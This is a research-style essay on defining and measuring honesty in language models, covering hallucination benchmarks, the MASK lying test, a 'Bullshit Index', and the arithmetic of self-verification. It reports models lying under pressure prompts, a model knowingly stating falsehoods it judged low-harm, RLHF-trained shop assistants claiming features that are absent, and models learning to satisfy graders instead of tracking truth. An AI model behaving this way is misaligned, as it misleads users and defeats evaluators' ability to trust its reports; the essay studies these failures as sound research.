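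The table gives results from autumn 2026, with the Gemini models at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives those for GPT-6.2 Astra. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, and the accuracy of Opus 5.5 is calculated from its index score of 48 and its guessing rate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. This ranking puts it above Opus 5.5 and sets the limits in its row.

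| Model | Right, % of questions | Guessed instead of declining, % of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, % of questions | True, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | at least 65 | 59 | at most 21 | at least 76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50 | 17 | 79 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 5 | 93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 2 | 96 |

Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 13 more wrong ones. Opus scores higher if wrong answers aren't penalised, while Carbon leads by 54 to 48 with the one-point penalty. Someone who can easily recognise a wrong answer might still prefer Opus, but a user who has to take the answer on trust has good reason to choose Carbon.

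A model can know more without guessing more. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The rate later rose, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the revised test. Developers now have some incentive to lower it, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

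These scores considerably weaken the lucky-guess objection. Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and got 93% of those right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have had to know the answers to about 93% of the whole test. The best accuracy Artificial Analysis listed in September, on the earlier version, was 67%. So Carbon almost certainly declines selectively, and whatever determines when it declines carries information about whether its draft would be right. The mechanism could be a check on each draft, or a learned tendency to avoid the kinds of question it usually gets wrong.

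### Questions outside the test

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple machine that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Because anyone can inspect how it works, we know what it will do with a question nobody has tried. A high score on AA-Omniscience doesn't give us that assurance about a model. A model that declined when unsure on exam-style questions, but invented facts when a user asked for a biography of a local councillor, could score as well as Carbon.

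A language-model agent generated the questions in AA-Omniscience from academic and industry sources, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* explains that the method is meant to make them unambiguous. But real users ask vague questions, build in false assumptions and want several paragraphs in reply. The firm also published 600 of the original questions to help developers improve their models, then dropped the public questions from the revised test in October 2026. A model can no longer score well by memorising those answers, but it may still have learned how to behave on questions that look like an exam.

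Evans and colleagues anticipated several problems with defining honesty by the quality of the output. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in 1,000 inputs, evaluators need thousands of inputs to measure the rate, and those inputs have to resemble real use. Human testers are slow and expensive. Automated testers may behave differently from people, so a system could be truthful during certification and lie to its users afterwards. If evaluators measure accuracy as the share of claims that are true, a system can also improve its score by adding obvious truths to every answer.

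Evans and colleagues suggest supplementing the tests with real conversations, for example by searching the first few hundred after release for falsehoods, if the users consent. Evaluators could also ask further questions after each error to see whether the system defends its mistake or corrects it. These checks cover only the conversations that someone examines. Evans and colleagues therefore see some use for measuring honesty in their sense during certification, by comparing a system's statements with its apparent beliefs, although they wouldn't rely on that alone.

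## Defining honesty by agreement with the model's beliefs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a football referee to separate honesty from truthfulness. If the referee accepts a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside, his call is false but not dishonest. In a second case, he wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, ignores their correct report and disallows a valid goal. He had all the information he needed, but his call is still honest because he believes it.

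Under a belief-based definition, a model that asserts only what it believes is honest, even when the belief is false. A model that asserts something true is dishonest if it believes the statement is false. To apply the definition, an evaluator has to find out what the model believes as well as what it asserts.

### How MASK tells lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

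The evaluators first give the model a pressure prompt, in which a falsehood would be useful, such as a request to draft a press statement for a client whom the real figure would embarrass. In separate, neutral prompts, they ask about the same fact with nothing at stake. They ask the direct question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

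Next, another language model reads each reply and identifies the answer it commits to. Hedges such as "some people say" don't count as commitments. This gives a statement, *S*, from the reply under pressure and a belief, *B*, from the neutral replies.

Finally, a program compares the results. If *S* differs from *B*, the model lied, and if *B* differs from the known answer, the model was inaccurate. Suppose the model writes in the press statement that the poverty rate is below 5%. If its neutral answers were also below 5%, the model was inaccurate but honest. If they were around 11%, its belief was accurate and the statement was a lie.

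Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that most lied in more than a third of the examples. Among the leading models they list, the rate ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that knowing more doesn't in itself make a model more honest, but weaker evidence that scale causes lying, since companies that train larger models also make different choices about fine-tuning.

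The labels seem fairly reliable. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true, and its replies matched the benchmark's labels 84% of the time.

But calling these statements lies also assumes that the model intends someone to believe them, which the benchmark doesn't test. Its designers tried to build intent into the scenarios by leaving out obvious fiction and silly requests. Some prompts still ask the model to write disinformation, and a false reply to those may show obedience more than any aim of the model's own. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, one researcher's preview of an attempt to repeat the test, leaves separating deception from role-play and instruction-following for later work.

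### Later scores

The best models now lie much less often on this test. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, has top scores of about 96% and a lowest score of about 42%. Scale AI's *MASK*, a September 2025 copy of the leaderboard, already had a top score of 96%, so most of the improvement at the top is more than a year old. More reasoning doesn't reliably raise scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% without extended reasoning and 82% with it, but o3-mini scored 50% at low reasoning effort and 47% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error.

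These scores give the share of examples on which the model didn't lie, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no stable belief count towards the score. According to Scale Labs, such cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses, so a model that scores 96% may have plainly stated its belief in only about two thirds of the examples.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so under MASK's rules it has no belief about his birthday. If it told a user "3 July", MASK wouldn't count this as a lie, because the statement contradicts no belief. A model could therefore invent every birthday it was asked for and still score perfectly on MASK.

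Results for 2026 models are mixed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests, reports scores of 95% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The replication preview covers seven newer models from several families. Most fit the old pattern, in which more accurate models were not more honest, but two of the most accurate were far more honest than the trend predicted.

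Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) steered it towards such claims. In its reasoning trace, the model recognised that the claim was false, but it complied partly because it judged the reply to be "low-harm".

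The belief-based definition and Fisher's classify that case differently. The model assessed the claim before making it, so it wasn't bullshitting by Fisher's wording, but it was lying by MASK's standard. The assessment in the trace makes the charge of lying more convincing. In Anthropic's automated audit of longer conversations, however, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier releases, so the result doesn't mean that the model was less honest in every respect.

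### Measuring indifference to belief

MASK counts statements that contradict a belief, but it doesn't separate Frankfurt's liar from his bullshitter. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure that does. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. A belief is a probability between 0 and 1 that a statement is true, and a claim is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. An index near 0 means that the claims depend closely on the beliefs. An index near 1 means that knowing what the model believes tells us almost nothing about what it will claim.

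Suppose a shopper asks three models which of four phones support 5G. All three models claim that phones 1 and 2 do and that phones 3 and 4 don't. In fact, phone 4 also supports it, so each model is right about three of the four phones. The table gives the probability each model assigns to each phone supporting 5G.

| Model | Phone 1 (claims yes) | Phone 2 (claims yes) | Phone 3 (claims no) | Phone 4 (claims no) | *r* | BI |
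|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |

For model A, the average belief is 0.9 when it claims yes and 0.1 when it claims no. Dividing the difference, 0.8, by the standard deviation of the beliefs, 0.4, and multiplying by √(0.5 × 0.5), because half the claims are yes, gives a correlation of 1. Model A's claims match its beliefs, and its error about phone 4 is an honest mistake. For model B, both averages are 0.5, so the correlation is 0. Its claims about phones 2 and 3 contradict its beliefs and happen to be right both times.

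Model C always claims the opposite of what it believes. Its index is as low as model A's, so a low index doesn't establish honesty. Liang and colleagues therefore also look at the sign of *r*, which is positive for a sincere model and negative for a systematic liar. No score based only on the answers could distinguish these three models.

The index can't score a model that makes the same claim whatever it believes, even though such a model is completely indifferent to its beliefs. If a sales assistant claimed that every phone supported 5G, for example, there would be no "no" claims to compare with the "yes" claims, so the correlation would be undefined.

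### Training a shop assistant to please

Liang and colleagues used the index to study the effects of training a model for user satisfaction. In their simulated shop, the user sees the prices of three products and asks for one with a particular feature. The assistant also has a table of product details, which may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it lacks it, or show neither. The researchers compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly.

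When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the feature was missing, false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Users were happier and gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, but the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

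The training seems to have changed what the models reported more than what they believed. They made positive claims much more often, even when their estimated belief was low. In one example, a user wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the table didn't give the panel type for two of the sets. Before training, the assistant said so, but afterwards it said both could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

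The two kinds of error also need different descriptions. When the assistant claims that a missing feature is present, it contradicts information it has, so the error resembles a lie. When the table doesn't show whether the feature is present, the assistant may have no belief to contradict, and a confident yes is closer to bullshit. A definition that only forbids a model from contradicting its beliefs would miss this second kind of error, which was more common, so a belief-based definition has to require that the model believe what it asserts.

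It also has to account for paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. An assistant can describe a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks while believing everything it says. In the shop, paltering became much more common after training, and its estimated harm to users' choices nearly doubled. MASK excludes such omissions by design.

Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than current leading models. The experiment also rewarded users' immediate satisfaction, before they could discover that the product lacked the feature. It shows that such training can detach a model's claims from its beliefs, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in the models people use now.

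In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues prompted several models to write out their reasoning before answering. This consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by a reported 20.9% and 11.5% with GPT-4o-mini. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers, and the effect on unsupported claims varied. Many of the prompts asked the model to sell or recommend something, so the extra reasoning may have helped it to sell. A language model graded the responses, and people who judged the same kind of material agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

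The reasoning prompt didn't significantly change the Bullshit Index of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, which was already above 0.95. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers calculated it only from cases with a known drawback. An honest model should disclose the drawback every time, so its claims would hardly vary, leaving too little variation for a meaningful correlation.

### What counts as a model's belief

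All these results depend on estimates of the model's beliefs. Liang and colleagues ask the model about the matter in a multiple-choice question and take the probability of the first token of its reply. Ren and colleagues use repeated neutral questions. Both methods estimate belief from the model's response to a different prompt, so strictly they measure whether it responds consistently across the two prompts.

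Ren and colleagues defend this by appealing to consistency. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also send a traveller there when asked for directions to the capital. Larger models pass such consistency checks more often, which gives some support to the idea that they have something like beliefs. But these checks can't detect a model that has learned to give the same convenient falsehood everywhere. Such a model would pass MASK, so Evans and colleagues' worry about "strategic delusion" applies here.

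Researchers can also train a probe, a simple program that uses the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. A probe doesn't rely on the model's answers, but it may pick up something that only tends to accompany truth. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that probes which worked on plain statements could fail when the statements contained "not". A probe that detected belief should distinguish "Paris is the capital of France" from "Paris is not the capital of France".

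Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be reasonably accurate, coherent with the model's other representations and uniform across subjects, and the model must use it in producing its output. The last condition excludes information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Researchers can test this condition by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

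However, the condition complicates measuring bullshit. If a representation had to affect every claim about its subject to count as a belief, a model that ignored its representations of phones when selling them would have no beliefs about phones, and its Bullshit Index would be meaningless. It is more reasonable to require that the model use the representation in some situations, such as answering a neutral question, so that it can still have a belief that it disregards in other situations.

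### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honesty

Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding a model for true answers can't guarantee honesty, even if every reward during training is correct. Developers might use this approach to avoid the problem of identifying the model's beliefs, hoping that it learns to report what it believes.

They give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples. One model could learn to report whether it believes the code is correct, while another could learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two models would give identical answers throughout training. They would differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first model would report the flaw, and the second would call the code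 correct.

The theorem concerns training methods that score models only on their behaviour and don't favour one model over another that performs equally well. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, such a method may produce the model that imitates the evaluator. A second theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Every model capable enough to earn the highest reward will then imitate the evaluator.

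The paper's title is stronger than its result. "May" in the first theorem means that honesty isn't guaranteed, and the proof doesn't estimate how likely it is. Real training methods may favour one kind of model over another, and developers could use feedback from inside the network. The proof also assumes that the model performs optimally in every situation, and that the model and developers divide the world into the same variables. Relaxing the second assumption would probably make the problem harder, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question that matched nothing in the model's picture of the world.

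A developer who trains self-verification by rewarding a model for catching its own errors can reward it only for catching errors that graders recognise. The model may learn to check whether its draft is true or whether a grader would accept it, and its training scores may be the same either way.

Friedl and colleagues also define an answer as honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. This definition suits their proof better than it suits questions about birthdays. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and assigns 3 July a probability of 1% and every other date less. By this definition, "3 July" is an honest answer, although the model assigns a 99% probability to its being wrong. For a user, an honest answer would have to convey that doubt. They acknowledge that a question can also ask for the model's degree of confidence, which would need a different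 definition.

### How a check can change a belief

On a belief-based definition, a model with a stable and well-founded belief that Paris is the capital of France can honestly say so without checking, just as people can honestly give their own names without checking them. This is a clear advantage over Fisher's definition, which treats the same unchecked claim as bullshit.

However, a model's belief connects its claim to the truth only to the extent that the truth shaped the belief. Under this definition, a model that believes a parody because its training text repeated it is honest when it repeats the parody. When a belief is not well-founded, as with a birthday that appeared once in the training text, a check can supply the missing connection to the truth.

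A check can also make the same words dishonest. If a model believes that a person was born on 3 July and says so, it has at worst made an honest mistake. But if it finds an October date in a reliable register, accepts it and still answers "3 July", it is lying. The belief-based definition therefore explains what is wrong with ignoring the result of a check, which a literal reading of Fisher's definition does not. This explanation works only if the model receives the result. If a separate program flags the date and the developer's software discards the warning, the model still believes what it says, and any dishonesty belongs to the system or the people who built it.

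Evaluators testing a model that checks its work couldn't rely on a neutral question asked in a fresh conversation, as in MASK, because the model's answer wouldn't reflect what it had found in the register. They would have to ask after the check, with its results still available to the model.

### How developers define honesty

Developers have defined honesty in more than one way. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty tests as measuring whether models provided accurate and factual information, a standard based on outputs. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, instead uses a standard based on belief. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and shouldn't express more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically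 true statements, which would cover paltering.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, has put more emphasis on the effect on the user. Its 2025 versions told models not to mislead people by intentionally making untrue statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. This rule involves the model's beliefs indirectly, because a model can't intentionally say something untrue unless it believes it to be untrue. The October 2026 revision lists honesty and transparency among five values and makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Anthropic's constitution gives honesty a more central place and treats it as close to an absolute rule.

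Self-verification is one way to meet the constitution's requirement about confidence. A model that is unsure of a birthday can check it, express its doubt or decline to answer, but it can't honestly state the date as a fact. The constitution applies these rules to sincere assertions and not to performances, such as a persuasive essay the user requested. This distinction makes some of MASK's examples harder to classify. When a developer uses a system prompt to request an argument that the moon landing was faked, the reply might be a performance to the developer and a sincere assertion to the user.

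## What must connect a check to a claim

A model can check a birthday before stating it and still take no account of whether the date is right. Fisher's definition requires only that something assess the claim, so it could be met by a check that approves every draft or by one whose verdict the system ignores. A process-based definition that excludes both cases must require that something check the draft, that the check be sensitive to whether the draft is true, and that the verdict influence the output.

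### Three ways to fail

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a developer notices that a model gets most obscure birthdays wrong and writes a rule that flags every answer to a birthday question. The rule flags false drafts more often than true ones, and the system withholds whatever the rule flags. But nothing examines the draft, so the rule would flag a correct date as readily as a wrong one. The topic of a question is some evidence about whether the answer is right, so one could call the rule a crude check. But the topic is evidence about the model's record on such questions, not about this particular answer.

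A system might compare each date in its draft with a website of invented birthdays and withhold the draft if the two differ. This system examines the draft and acts on the verdict, but its check isn't truth-sensitive. If a good check flags 3 July and the system outputs that date anyway, the check lacks only influence on the output.

A check's verdict can influence an answer without changing it. When a good check passes a true draft, the user sees the same answer as without the check, but the verdict still has influence if a flag would have led the system to revise or withhold the answer.

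### Believing something for a reason

Philosophers call the human counterpart of influence the "basing relation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Most philosophers think a justified belief must be based on a reason in this way. Being based on a reason isn't enough for justification, because people also believe things for bad reasons. For a model's claim, truth-sensitivity corresponds to having a good reason, and influence corresponds to believing the claim for that reason.

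Keith Lehrer's 1971 example of a superstitious lawyer separates having a good argument for a belief from holding the belief because of that argument. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because a card reading indicated it, and he has absolute faith in the cards. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that really does show the client is innocent of that murder. He sees that the argument is correct, but he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that it could never convince him on its own, and he keeps his belief only because of the cards.

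Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, saying that someone who believes solely because of the cards doesn't know that his client is innocent. Goldman's view is more useful for judging a self-verification step. If the argument had pointed to guilt, the lawyer would still have believed his client was innocent. Similarly, a model that writes out a sound check but gets its answer elsewhere would give the same answer if the check had failed, so the check gives the user no reason to trust it.

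On a causal account, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes the belief. Blake-Turner notes in a guide to the debate that such accounts remain popular despite the problem of deviant causal chains. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg, and then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it isn't his reason for thinking that his leg hurts.

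The same thing could happen to a verdict. Suppose a flag always comes with a long explanation, which makes the request exceed a time limit, so the software passes the question to a backup model. The backup model gives the right date. The verdict improved the output, but nothing in the system treated the verdict as evidence against the draft.

Kevin McCain tries to solve the problem with James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if a suitable intervention on X would change Y. McCain explains in *Interventionism Defended* (2015) that an intervention on X must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. To change "the verdict alone", an experimenter therefore has to replace "passed" with "flagged" while leaving the question and the draft unchanged.

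McCain also requires a reason to be a *direct* cause of the belief, which means that changing the reason would change the belief even with other causes held fixed. Seeing Sylvia fails this test, because a scalded leg would hurt no matter who had come into the room. The flag that triggers the backup model also fails, because changing the verdict no longer changes which model answers once the explanation's length is held fixed.

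This requirement seems too strict. If someone infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, McCain's account implies that their belief in *t* doesn't rest on *p*, although he allows that it depends on *p*. Verdicts usually affect answers through similar intermediate steps. For example, a flag prompts a new search, the search finds another date, and that date goes into the answer. It seems wrong to deny that the verdict properly influenced that answer. A better requirement is that the verdict affect the output because of what it indicates about the draft. Applying this requirement takes judgement about which routes count, and philosophers haven't agreed on a general rule for separating deviant causal chains from ordinary ones.

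### Where the comparison with people strains

Models are easier to study than people in one respect. An experimenter can rerun a model and change only the check's verdict, which is impossible with the lawyer and his card reading.

Backup reasons make the results harder to interpret. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an account on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. This is close to the idea of influence, but it can miss a reason that has a duplicate. If a register and a repeated attempt both flag 3 July, the system may withhold the date even after an experimenter changes one of the verdicts to "passed". Each check would appear to have no influence when tested alone, so the experimenter would have to change both verdicts together to detect their influence.

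On other accounts, called doxastic accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but that doesn't make his belief about the weather, for example, rest on his belief in God. A doxastic account would be even less suitable for models, because a model can write that it relied on a check when it didn't.

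The basing relation also holds between one person's mental states, whereas a check and a claim can come from different programs. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the relation to language models anyway, using epistemic terms to describe what a system's outputs do, not any inner experience. He had a model choose ways to speed up computer programs and explain its choices. Only 41% of its explanations matched what happened in the machine, but its choices worked far more often. In one case it recommended processing several numbers at once to reduce delays in fetching data from memory. The program ran faster, but not for that reason. When the model tuned the settings used to train other models, 90% of its diagnoses were right but only 60% of its remedies worked.

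Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions don't rest on its explanations. The results don't show this, because an action can be based on an explanation even when only one of them is correct. A doctor can base a treatment on a wrong diagnosis and still choose a drug that works, or base it on a correct diagnosis and choose the wrong drug. Testing whether the model acted on its explanations would have required changing an explanation and seeing whether the action changed too.

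### What a verdict does to accuracy

When a system revises the drafts it flags, the effect of a check on accuracy depends on four rates. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are true. The check flags a share *d* of the false drafts (the detection rate) and a share *f* of the true ones (the false-alarm rate). Revision then makes a share *r* of the flagged false drafts true (the repair rate) and a share *s* of the flagged true drafts false (the spoiling rate). The system leaves unflagged drafts unchanged.

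A share *a*·*f*·*s* of all the answers therefore starts true and ends false, while a share (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r* starts false and ends true. Subtracting the first from the original accuracy and adding the second gives the final accuracy:

*a*′ = *a* − *a*·*f*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r*.

The step improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r* is greater than *a*·*f*·*s*. A more accurate model has fewer wrong drafts to repair and more correct ones to spoil, so a step with the same *d*, *r*, *f* and *s* can make a weak model more accurate and a strong one less accurate.

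Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use an equivalent formula, with one rate for keeping right answers and another for correcting wrong ones. They had models reconsider by asking each question again. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo got only 3.2% of its right answers wrong the second time, but because it had started at 93.6%, this lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points. Correcting 23.9% of its few wrong answers raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points, leaving it at 92.1%.

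The formula also gives a break-even accuracy, *d*·*r* / (*d*·*r* + *f*·*s*), above which the step lowers accuracy. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports the two products for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tests. Chain-of-verification, in which a model answers questions designed to test its draft, corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong, so its break-even point is about 84%. RARR, which uses outside evidence, corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong, so its break-even point is about 91%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rates stay constant and the model repeats the step many times, accuracy settles at the break-even point, wherever it started.

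Detection alone can't raise this measure of accuracy. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for error rates and notes that the repair rate is near zero for rare facts the model never learned, unless the system supplies the right value. On questions like the one about Adam Kalai's birthday, *d* could therefore be close to 1 without the model giving more right answers.

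Knowing how often a verifier's verdicts are correct is also not enough, because that figure combines the errors it detected with the correct drafts it passed. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models correctly judged whether their answers were right 60–80% of the time, but self-correction based on those judgements still broke more answers than it fixed.

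### Three systems that scores confuse

Three hypothetical systems each answer 100 questions, and each gets 70 right in its first draft. System A's check flags 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones, which is 18 wrong drafts and 7 right ones. When it revises them, it corrects 9 of the 18 wrong drafts and spoils 3 of the 7 right ones, so it ends with 76 right answers.

System B writes a check that flags the same drafts as A's, but B never uses the verdict. Instead, it answers each question several times and outputs the most common answer. It also gets 76 right.

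System C flags 20% of its drafts at random, 14 right and 6 wrong. It revises them as A does, spoiling 6 of the right drafts and correcting 3 of the wrong ones, so it ends with 67 right.

An experimenter can measure the verdicts' influence by comparing each system's answers when every verdict is "passed" with its answers when every verdict is "flagged". This example assumes that revision changes every flagged wrong draft, possibly to another wrong answer, and that any change to a right draft makes it wrong. Systems A and C then each change 60 answers, made up of all 30 wrong drafts and 30 of the 70 right ones. System B changes none.

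| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged, of 30 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Right drafts flagged, of 70 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Right answers at the end, of 100 | 76 | 76 | 67 |
| Answers changed by forcing the verdict, of 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A and B can't be told apart by their accuracy, although only A uses its check. The check influences the output in both A and C, but C's flags carry no information about which drafts are wrong. C's lower score distinguishes it from A here only because all three systems started with 70 right drafts. If C had started with 81 right drafts and the same rates, it would also have finished with about 76.

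To distinguish all three, a researcher needs to know both how the verdicts relate to the truth and how the outputs depend on the verdicts. Even then, the researcher couldn't detect the rule that flags every birthday. If 25 of the 100 questions were about birthdays, and the model got 18 of those wrong and 7 right, the rule's column in the table could be identical to A's. To detect the rule, the researcher would have to keep the question the same, replace a false draft with a true one, and see whether the verdict changed.

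System B's claims may still be truth-regarding, because agreement between repeated attempts can be evidence that an answer is true. But the written check adds no evidence, and a user who trusts the answer because of that check is like someone who trusts the lawyer because of his argument.

### How weak a useful check can be

A check doesn't have to be very good to help. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simplified multi-step problem in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. The model proposes each step and gets it right with probability *μ*. It then checks the step and either accepts it or tries again from the same point until it accepts one. Accepting a wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

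On any attempt, the model proposes and accepts a right step with probability *μ*(1 − *f*). It proposes and accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − *μ*)(1 − *d*). Since it discards everything else, the step it finally accepts is right with probability

*μ*(1 − *f*) / [*μ*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *μ*)(1 − *d*)].

This is greater than *μ* exactly when *d* is greater than *f*. Yu and colleagues state the same condition as a requirement that the rate of false alarms, *f*, and the rate of missed errors, 1 − *d*, add up to less than 1. Flagging steps by coin toss gives a sum of exactly 1 and leaves accuracy unchanged.

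In one of their examples, the model gets 80% of its proposed steps right, rejects 30% of the right ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the steps it accepts are right. Over ten steps, the check raises the chance of a right answer from 11% to 50%. A check only slightly better than a coin toss, which rejects 55% of wrong steps and 45% of right ones, would still raise it to about 16%.

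A check is truth-sensitive when *d* exceeds *f*, which is also the theorem's condition for improving accuracy. So in this simplified problem, every truth-sensitive check that the model acts on improves accuracy. That isn't true of System A's method of revision, because the theorem assumes that a new attempt is as good, on average, as the first. Flagging all of A's drafts would reduce its right answers from 70 to 55. With these revisions, *d* has to be more than twice *f* for accuracy to improve. A check with *d* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2 would meet all three conditions and still lower accuracy to 68.5%.

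System A could avoid the problem by withholding flagged drafts instead of revising them. It would then give 75 answers, of which 63 (84%) would be right. The theorem's formula also applies here, because both procedures keep only what passes. If System C withheld its flagged drafts, 56 of its 80 remaining answers would be right, which is still 70%.

The theorem also assumes unlimited retries. In the example with an 80% success rate, ten accepted steps take nearly 17 attempts on average. If a rejection is a sign that the problem is too hard for the model, further attempts are also less likely to succeed, and Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. The detection rate may also be lower than it looks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a verifier can catch random errors very well but miss the ones its own generator tends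 to make. Researchers therefore need to measure *d* on the model's own mistakes rather than on planted errors.

Yu and colleagues tested self-verification in very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, that did multiplication and Sudoku without natural language. Checking and retrying improved accuracy on hard problems, except in the smallest models. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On problems like those in training, the multiplication models became more accurate and rejected fewer correct steps, but they also accepted more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that training had this effect because false alarms use up a limited number of attempts, and because making a model accept more steps is easier than making it better at recognising errors. Whether much larger language models respond the same way is an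 open question.

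## Checks that use only the model's own knowledge

Without outside sources, a check can draw only on what the model learned in training. If accuracy still rises, the check itself may have caused the gain, as it did for System A, or something introduced along with the check may have caused it, as with System B. The usual other causes are extra answers to choose from, extra computation, and a second prompt containing instructions that the first one lacked.

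### Chain-of-verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model check its draft by answering questions about it. In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and ChatGPT's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then writes verification questions about the draft, such as where Clinton was born, and answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston. Given the draft and these answers, the model writes a revised response that keeps Trump and drops the other two.

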